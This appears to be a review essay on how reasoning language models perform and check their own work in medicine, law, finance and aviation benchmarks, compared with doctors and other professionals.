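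Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess judgement under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, adds one new fact, and asks how much more or less likely the diagnosis is, or how much more or less appropriate the treatment is, given that fact. No question has a single right answer, so responses are scored against a panel of experts' answers.

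Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in a patient with a cough and a fever, then learns that the patient owns a cat. Eight of ten experts say this changes nothing, and two say it makes pneumonia slightly more likely. Under the usual scoring, "no change" earns 1 point, "slightly more likely" earns 2/8 = 0.25, and "much more likely" earns 0.

McCoy and colleagues published a test of this kind in *NEJM AI* in 2025, with 750 questions from 10 collections. The people in their comparison were 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully qualified attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores for five of the ten models:

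| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (reasoning) | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat students on several of the collections but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. All the models scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice exams. The early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview scored about five points below GPT-4o, although it usually scores higher on medical tests.

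The reasoning models chose the extreme ratings too often. In particular, they often treated a new fact as important when the experts thought it changed nothing. Training could encourage this, because exam questions rarely reward a model for saying that a fact makes no difference, and ordinary RLVR gives no reward for a moderate opinion. Damani and colleagues found that such training made a model's stated confidence less accurate outside the task it was trained on.

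But a reasoning model also got the highest score, so training in reasoning doesn't always make this kind of judgement worse. Lower scores may partly reflect a different way of using the scale. If experts rarely choose the extremes, a model can raise its score by avoiding them, even if it doesn't understand why a fact is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the models that doctors use now.

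### Which failures have shrunk?

DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely across four of these tests. It lost 9 points when the right answer was missing and about 4 after a wrong start, but it scored only 52% on the questions designed to penalize habitual answers and 55.5% on script concordance. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so "robust reasoning" doesn't seem to be a single skill.

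The clearest improvement is on the mARC questions, where the top score rose from 52% to 75% between the two studies. Being misled by a wrong first guess was already a minor problem for the strongest models of 2025, and mostly affected small models that had learned by imitation. In both cases, the correct answer is in the list and the model has to reject a plausible wrong one.

Progress is less clear on questions where a model should reject every option or admit that information is missing. GPT-5.2 still accepted a wrong answer in about half of the difficult cases with no correct option, although some of those questions may be flawed. In April 2026, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reported that 21 models were still weak at listing possible diagnoses when they had little information. Hallucination rates vary widely among current models, so overconfidence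 may depend more on the developer than on the release year.

Running Bedi and colleagues' 68 questions on the models of late 2026 would cost very little. A clinician has already checked the questions, and a few dozen doctors could take the same test. If the doctors also lost 10 points when the correct answer was removed from the options, DeepSeek-R1's 2025 result would look ordinary.

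## How do reasoning models do on realistic patient cases?

Someone treating a real patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop investigating, and a correct diagnosis is of little use if the treatment is wrong. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, reasoning models did parts of this work better than doctors, although most of the cases were presented in writing.

### One question or test at a time

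In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The journal chooses such cases because they are difficult and instructive. *Science* published the study in October 2026.

Each simulation starts with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis.

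A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the final diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same care as the correct one. Each visit costs $300, plus the list prices of the tests.

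| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system for organising a model's work on a case. Even without it, o3 was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians, though it spent over twice as much.

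The 21 physicians were at a serious disadvantage because they were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they couldn't use search engines or other online references. The original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. The physicians had no time limit and spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, but the models tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the gap.

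The version in *Science* gives the physicians a fairer test. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in about 83% of cases and physicians who could look things up were right in about 36%, which is still a very large gap. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) likewise describes the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, whereas the 2025 version reported a fourfold difference. Access to references probably explains much of the drop, though the two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways.

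But every patient in these cases was ill, so the simulation can't measure how often a model would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a harmless complaint. That rate is another form of the false alarm rate *f*.

### What the panel adds

In MAI-DxO, a single model plays five doctors who debate each step:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
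- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and against expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

Two of the model's roles, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Checklist, do most of the checking. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the system as able to "verify its own reasoning" before it proceeds. The developers instruct the model to check at every step, whether or not it would have done so unprompted. But the same model plays both Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis, so Dr. Challenger may miss the errors that Dr. Hypothesis makes.

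The panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, or ten more correct diagnoses in 304 cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2025 version, the o3 panel scored 62 points higher than the physicians, and o3 alone scored about 59 points higher. The panel had a much clearer effect on cost, which fell by 40%.

Weaker models gained more from the panel. The average improvement across all models was 11 points, and the improvement was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models. Perhaps these two already do some of what the panel is instructed to do. But they also had fewer errors to fix, so the pattern is only weak evidence that their own checking made the panel redundant. Running several panels and choosing the best diagnosis did produce a significant gain for o3, but extra attempts can help even when no one challenges the diagnosis.

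The main results compare whole panels, not panels with one role removed, so Dr. Challenger's contribution is unknown. Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 disagreed and report that o3 tended to stick to its first impression, while the panel looked for evidence against it.

In one of these cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795. It did well here by starting with a better idea rather than by catching a mistake, since Dr. Hypothesis had raised the possibility of a poison in the first round.

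DoNews describes a similar example from the *Science* version. GPT-5, working alone, investigated nerve disorders in a patient with weak legs, bruises and bleeding gums. The panel linked the symptoms to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C, and found scurvy.

### Emergency patients in Boston

The best evidence from real patients comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital, without first rewriting them as tidy case summaries. At three points in each patient's stay, they asked o1 and two attending physicians for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written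 them, and when asked to guess the source, they nearly always answered "can't tell".

The table shows how often the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

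At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first physician was only two patients. The model's advantage was therefore largest at triage, when doctors have the least information and the least time to think.

These are impressive results for a model from 2024, but they come from two physicians at one hospital. The task was also narrower than emergency medicine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey notes that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same, and add that emergency doctors often need to decide who needs treatment now and where to send them, not the exact diagnosis.

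The paper also compares o1-preview, a reasoning model, with GPT-4, an ordinary one. On 70 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, presented in full, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. On a different set of 18 teaching cases, however, o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or physicians at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. It listed a median of 92% of them.

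### A right diagnosis and a good treatment

Brodeur and colleagues tested management, meaning the choice of what to do next, separately from diagnosis. They used cases from earlier studies, in which physicians had worked either with GPT-4 or with ordinary references:

| Median score | Six diagnosis cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
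| Physicians with ordinary references | 74% | 34% |

The reasoning model's advantage over GPT-4 was small and not significant for diagnosis, but large for management. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the physicians "cannot be cleanly attributed" to the model being better. That seems right, because there were only five cases and graders awarded points for matching items in a scoring guide, which may favour a model that lists every possible step over a busy doctor who writes down the important ones.

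*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of eight physicians, four current or recent models, and Doctorina, a commercial product that combines several OpenAI models. It used 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish, with a language model playing the patient. Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, and one is a co-founder.

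Other physicians judged the main diagnosis, the workup (the plan for further tests) and the first treatment. The two scores in the middle of the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Main diagnosis right | Workup score | Treatment score | Treatment poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 5.3% |
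| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 5 came third for diagnosis and first for treatment. Gemini beat the physicians by ten points on diagnosis and by less than two on treatment. Within each group, correct diagnosis and good treatment were only weakly correlated, between 0.09 and 0.29. Doctorina got 27 diagnoses wrong, but in 14 of those cases it still scored good or excellent on both workup and treatment. In 23 other cases, it got the diagnosis right but scored below good on at least one of the two.

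This makes sense, because two chest infections may need the same antibiotic, and a patient with an obvious diagnosis may have an allergy that rules out the usual drug. Checking the diagnosis is therefore not enough to show that the prescription is right.

The comparison with Doctorina needs some caution. The reviewers could see who or what had produced each answer, and the researchers chose the main outcome after collecting the data. They ran Doctorina four times and excluded two runs because the head of development said they used a different version of the software. They based the main result on whichever of the other two runs had fewer technical failures. However, the remaining run showed almost the same lead over the physicians, at 23.7 points for diagnosis instead of 25.0.

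The authors had no stake in the other four models, so there is less reason to suspect bias in those results. The models' only special instruction was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient, and all four beat the physicians at diagnosis. But each physician handled 30 text consultations in one session of about six hours, without references. Doctors who could see their patients and look up a dose would probably do better.

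### How often could the advice do serious harm?

An average score can hide a few dangerous answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to count them, using 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the researchers listed dozens of things a doctor might do, 4,249 across all the cases. Three physicians rated how much harm each action could cause if a doctor took it when it was inappropriate or omitted it when the patient needed it. An error counts as severe only if all three agreed.

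The first version tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in 22%. Recommending nothing but reassurance would have led to at least one severe error in 29% of cases. In a 2026 update with newer models and revised scoring, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The safest systems may have improved a great deal, but the two ranges aren't strictly comparable.

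Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 77% of severe errors in the first version and over 80% in the update. Some are less alarming because the grading program often counts a step as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and many omissions concern advice to the patient or follow-up visits. The rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the model's plan exactly and added nothing.

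Reasoning models were not clearly safer. DeepSeek-R1 was among the best in the first version, but o4-mini was among the worst, with about 40 severe errors in 100 cases. Across all 31 models, being a reasoning model did not significantly predict either safety or completeness (how often a model recommended every important step). It predicted only what Wu and colleagues call restraint, avoiding steps of doubtful value. o3-mini had the highest restraint of any model and the lowest completeness, recommending every important step in only 28% of cases.

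These results suggest a limit on how much self-verification can improve safety. A model that rereads its plan line by line may catch a dangerous drug, but it won't catch an omitted test, because the plan has no line for it. To find an omission, the model has to return to the patient's details and check what else the patient needs. Training on mathematics gives little practice at this, because a missing step in a solution usually leads to a wrong answer or an obvious gap, whereas an incomplete treatment plan can look finished.

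Wu and colleagues also had some models review plans. In the update, when they matched the number of models and the final reviewer, a review by a different model improved the score by 2.6 points more than a review by the model that wrote the plan. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some teams did worse than the best single model. A different model might help because it may be right where the first was wrong. In the Polish study, at least one of the four other models was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina misdiagnosed, though someone would still have to work out which model to believe.

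Ten doctors completed 30 of the original cases using ordinary references. The safest model scored about 10 points higher than the doctors on safety, while the doctors scored 19 points higher than the weakest models. Doctors who don't use AI also make dangerous omissions, so a model's error rate is most informative when compared with theirs.

### When doctors use the models

Doctors don't necessarily benefit from having a good model. The physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' diagnosis cases came from a 2024 randomised trial of GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. Access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores, although the model did much better by itself.

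On the management cases, by contrast, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, writing for the Science Media Centre, suggests that doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI. The diagnosis results count against this as a general explanation, since deferring would have raised the physicians' scores to about GPT-4's 92%. The doctors and the model could also have had similar average scores while giving different answers.

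In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each of 101 attending physicians wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They wrote two using ordinary references, two using GPT-5.4 and two using any resource they liked, in varying order. Access to AI significantly improved their plans.

Many of the doctors hardly used GPT-5.4, though. Those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, evidently because the doctors and the model missed different things.

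The trial measured written plans rather than patient outcomes, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice to test whether doctors would follow it. A trial that did so could treat the doctor as an external verifier and measure the same four rates as in the accuracy formula. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a doctor rejects half of its wrong advice and finds the right answer in half of those cases. Then *hr* is 0.25, and the doctor improves on the model only if they turn less than 2.8% of its right advice into wrong answers. A doctor who is too sceptical can therefore do as much damage as one who is too trusting. To measure both tendencies, a trial needs to give doctors right and wrong advice without telling them which is which.

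Tests with real patients have begun. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a primary care clinic. DoNews reports that Microsoft plans to let patients at an American medical centre use its system directly.

### An experiment that would isolate checking

None of these studies shows how much self-verification contributed. o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than how often they check their work. MAI-DxO adds a challenger but also changes how the model forms ideas and chooses tests, and Doctorina combines several models. The comparison of reviewers in NOHARM comes closest, but its overall score doesn't separate noticing an error from fixing it.

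A better experiment would give one model the same cases under five conditions:

1. *Ordinary reasoning.* The model works as usual.
2. *Checks removed.* Software deletes each passage in which the model re-examines a possible diagnosis or treatment, and the model continues from there.
3. *Prompted check.* After answering, the model looks for evidence against its answer and for anything it left out, then revises.
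4. *Plain retry.* The model answers again with the same amount of extra computation but no instruction to check.
5. *External verifier.* A doctor, or a different model with access to medical guidelines, reviews the first answer before the model revises it.

Comparing ordinary reasoning with reasoning that has its checks removed would show how much the model's written checks help, though any checking it does without writing it down would remain in both. The plain retry would show how much of the benefit of a prompted check comes from extra computation. If the external verifier did much better than the prompted check, the model probably lacks knowledge or judgement that a longer trace can't supply.

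The reviewer, whether model or doctor, should record a verdict before any revision, so that researchers can calculate *h*, *f*, *r* and *b* separately. Some of the patients should have nothing seriously wrong. Each case should come in two versions, one with fixed notes and one where the model can order more tests. With fixed notes, the model can improve only by rethinking its answer, but when it can order tests, a good check might lead it to order a blood test it had missed. Graders who don't know the experimental condition should score diagnosis, treatment and severe omissions separately.

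The experiment would need more cases than most of these studies had. If checking corrected 4% of answers and made 1% wrong, it would take about 430 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's simulation had 304. Computing would be a minor expense, since Nori and colleagues put the cost of running o3 at about 15 cents per case. Most of the money would go to doctors for grading the treatments.

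## What is known about law, finance and other high-stakes work?

The evidence is much thinner outside medicine. The main tests in law, finance and other professions grade a finished answer or document, so they don't show whether the model caught any of its own errors. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) comes closer by testing ways to estimate a model's confidence on legal exam questions, among others, but a low confidence estimate doesn't show that the model has found the mistake.

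These tests do show what kinds of errors models make. A model could catch some of them by rereading its work, but it would need an outside source to catch others.

### Looking up a citation

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a statute or court decision cited in a legal argument exists. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on citing Thai statutes from memory. It counted a citation as invented if the law didn't exist or had no section with the cited number.

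The 13 proprietary models and two open DeepSeek models invented almost no citations. Small models did much worse, with Qwen3-8B inventing 19.2% of the sections it cited. Further training in law reduced GLM 5.3 Flash's share of invented citations only slightly, from 14.9% to 11.1%.

Models seem to remember court decisions less well than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the sources in models' essay answers and found that about 67% of the references to court decisions were false, compared with 15% of those to statutes. A model that almost never invents a Thai statute may therefore still invent a court case.

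The Japanese study also compared a reasoning model, o3, with two ordinary ones. These are the results for the prompt that led to the fewest false references:

| Model | References | False references | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 552 | 126 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 17 | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 18 | 5.1% |

o3 had the highest share of false references, but it also gave nearly three times as many correct ones as GPT-4o. The three models differ in many ways and are all well over a year old, so this doesn't show that reasoning training causes false citations. It does show that a strong reasoning model can produce a lot of them.

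### When the source is real but wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses court cases about AI-generated citations to list the ways a citation can be wrong. Besides inventing a case, a model can attach one case's name to another's reference, give the wrong page, or quote words that the decision doesn't contain. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) adds errors of substance, such as citing a real article of the Chinese Civil Code as the rule on a couple's joint debts when it governs their joint property.

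Even an accurate citation may not support the argument it is used for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether a source supports the particular claim in the relevant court and on the relevant date. For example, a judge's dissenting opinion is a real source, but it lacks the authority of a statute that governs the case.

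Suppose a model has a copy of a supply contract and has to argue that a late delivery entitles the buyer to cancel. Its draft might contain these errors:

| Error in the draft | Would rereading catch it? | Outside source needed |
|---|---|---|
| It swaps the buyer and the seller in one paragraph | Probably | None |
| It gives the notice period as 30 days, but the contract says 14 | Yes, if the model also rereads the contract | None |
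| It cites an invented case | Only if the model doubts its own memory | A legal database |
| It misquotes a real case | Rarely | The text of the decision |
| It relies on a decision that a higher court has overturned | Rarely | An up-to-date database |
| It wrongly treats a two-week delay as serious enough to cancel | Perhaps, if the argument is clearly weak | An expert, or a court's ruling |

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) calls the second kind of error an intrinsic hallucination, because the model misstates a document it was given. A model can sometimes catch the third kind without a database too. The Chinese Civil Code has 1,260 articles, so a model that has learned this can reject a citation to Article 1300.

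*Legal LLM Hallucination* cites work by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools still give some incorrect answers, or answers their sources don't support, even when they retrieve documents from a database.

### Judging a legal argument

Experts often disagree about how good a legal argument is. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. Three legal experts scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by nearly two points on average.

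Three language models graded the full set of essay answers, and each answer received the lowest of the three scores. Fan and colleagues tested this method against three experts. For each expert, the automated score was closer than the expert's own score to the average of the other two experts' scores in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases. The automated grades therefore seem good enough for comparing models, though they can't settle a real dispute.

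GPT-5 scored highest on the essay questions, with 70.2 out of 100. The models' common faults included flawed legal reasoning and citations of wrong or nonexistent authorities.

A multiple-choice experiment gives a better idea of where reasoning might help. Researchers gave models 385 questions, each listing five legal statements, and asked which statements were correct. The models chose from 4, 8, 16 or all 32 possible combinations. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary model built on the same base as DeepSeek-R1.

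| Options offered | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| 16 | 28.9% | 36.9% |
| 32 | 16.0% | 24.9% |

A model choosing among four options can often find the right combination after judging only one or two statements, but with 32 options it has to judge all five correctly. If it judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it will score *p*⁵. DeepSeek-R1's 24.9% then corresponds to about 76% accuracy per statement, and DeepSeek-V3's 16.0% to about 69%.

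This resembles the medical tests in which reasoning helped models reject wrong options. DeepSeek-R1 may have examined each statement more carefully, but the experiment didn't record how often it checked its work.

On a larger set of questions, all the models did worse when asked which statements were *incorrect*, and reasoning models dropped especially far. Questions phrased this way may just be harder, but if the models misread some of them, rereading should have helped.

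### Arithmetic and assumptions

Suppose a model has to value a company that will generate $10 million in cash next year. If that amount grows by 3% a year forever and investors require an 8% return, a standard formula values the company at

10 / (0.08 − 0.03) = $200 million

The model can check the division by repeating it or running a line of code. It can also catch some mistakes because the result makes no sense. For example, if it typed 9% for growth instead of 3%, the formula would give minus $1 billion.

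But with growth of 4%, the formula gives $250 million, which looks just as reasonable as $200 million. Rereading the calculation can't show which growth rate is right. The model needs the company's accounts and plans to check the $10 million, and current market data to check the 8%. Growth over the coming decades is a forecast that no source can confirm today, so the most useful check is to show how much the valuation depends on it.

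*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, tested models on 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks also wrote 10 to 30 grading criteria for each. Some criteria deduct points, for example for discussing a real but irrelevant section of the tax code. The model o4-mini judged whether each response met the criteria, and it agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

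The tasks were meant to be solvable without tools, but Akyürek and colleagues also let some models search the web and run code on the harder half. Letting models run code as well as search barely changed their scores. In finance, GPT-5 scored 38.2% with search alone and 38.1% with both. This suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, at least on tasks designed to need only reasoning.

Web search had mixed effects. It raised o3's score on the harder legal tasks from 35.2% to 39.8% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.7% to 25.5%. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying too heavily on search results instead of giving a coherent answer. The results come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

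The most common failures were wrong judgements, incomplete reasoning and working that the model didn't explain. A reader can't easily recompute a figure to check it without knowing how the model got it.

When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best scores on the full set were 51% in finance and 50% in law. According to Scale Labs, Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, has since reached 59.5% in finance. The latest legal results from Scale Labs include these:

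| Model | Score on legal tasks |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.0% |
| o3 | 48.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is far stronger than GPT-5 in mathematics but scores six points lower here. One possible reason is that the criteria reward thorough coverage, so a brief answer can lose points even if it is entirely correct. The models' effort settings also varied, with Claude Fable 5.2 run at a lower setting than Fable 5.1.

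Models' scores vary widely across other recent tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on them. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers law, finance and nine other fields, the best model scores 12%. The gap probably has more to do with how hard the tasks are than with the professions.

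### Does more thinking improve professional work?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the broadest test of professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing spreadsheets, legal documents and slides. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The main results use 220 of the tasks. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time, and newer models have since passed 50%.

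Several of these tests compare closely related models, or one model at different levels of effort:

| Test | Comparison | Gain from more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LEXam, essays | DeepSeek-V3.2 without and with long reasoning | 0.5 points |
| LEXam, essays | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 points |
| PRBench, law | Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.5 points |
| GDPval | o3 at different effort levels | up to 4.3 points |
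| GDPval | GPT-5 at different effort levels | up to 6.1 points |

The first gain is small enough to be due to chance. The others suggest that reasoning helps a little, but the gains could come from better first drafts as well as from checking. The models in the second and third rows also had different training.

In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work rigorously before submitting it, and experts' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points. Most of the prompt's mandatory steps concerned appearance, such as converting each page to an image and looking for text that was cut off, but in one the model had to match each instruction to the part of the work that fulfilled it.

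The model inspected its files visually in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, so many remained. Converting a page to an image works partly because it gives the model new evidence, as a unit test does, but it doesn't help the model notice an unsound legal argument. The prompt also contained advice about fonts, file types and brevity, so the 5 points can't all be credited to checking.

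When experts preferred the professional's work, the most common reason across the models was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Such failures are a promising target for self-verification because the model can check its work against the instructions in the prompt. That should be easier than noticing that a treatment plan is missing a test.

Newer models don't always do better on professional work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that, on its own version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap implies that GPT-6 Astra would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. It may have stopped before checking its work properly, but turns also include research and drafting, so it may have done less of those instead.

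### What an expert's check costs

A professional can act as the external verifier, but this takes time. In GDPval, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If GPT-5's work is good enough 39% of the time, and the expert redoes the rest, the average time is

109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes

Adding about five minutes for the model to run brings the total to 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as the expert. Reviewing a model's work saves time only if the model succeeds on more than about 27% of tasks (109/404). GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the expert down.

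This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work. Two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. Other experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is less than 2% of all its attempts, but a single catastrophic failure could outweigh the time saved on hundreds of other attempts.

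### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

In engineering and operations, a simulator can reveal some errors before they hurt anyone. The recent tests in this area cover aviation but not nuclear or chemical plants. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) uses 300 multiple-choice questions about airport operations and regulations, while *PilotBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict an aircraft's path within safety limits.

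In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The 73 tasks cover two types of aircraft. A model succeeds only if it completes the procedure without breaking a safety rule drawn from the aircraft's operating handbook. The best model succeeded in 72.6% of attempts.

In most failed attempts, the model achieved every critical goal but left some other part of the procedure unfinished. Models also skipped steps they had carried out in other attempts at the same task. They were evidently able to perform these steps, so comparing their actions with a checklist before finishing might have caught the omissions.

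Other errors would be harder to catch this way. Yuan and colleagues found that several models gave the same mistaken reasons for actions that conflicted with the handbook. A second attempt or a review by a different model could easily repeat such a mistake, so the checker would need to consult the handbook for that aircraft.
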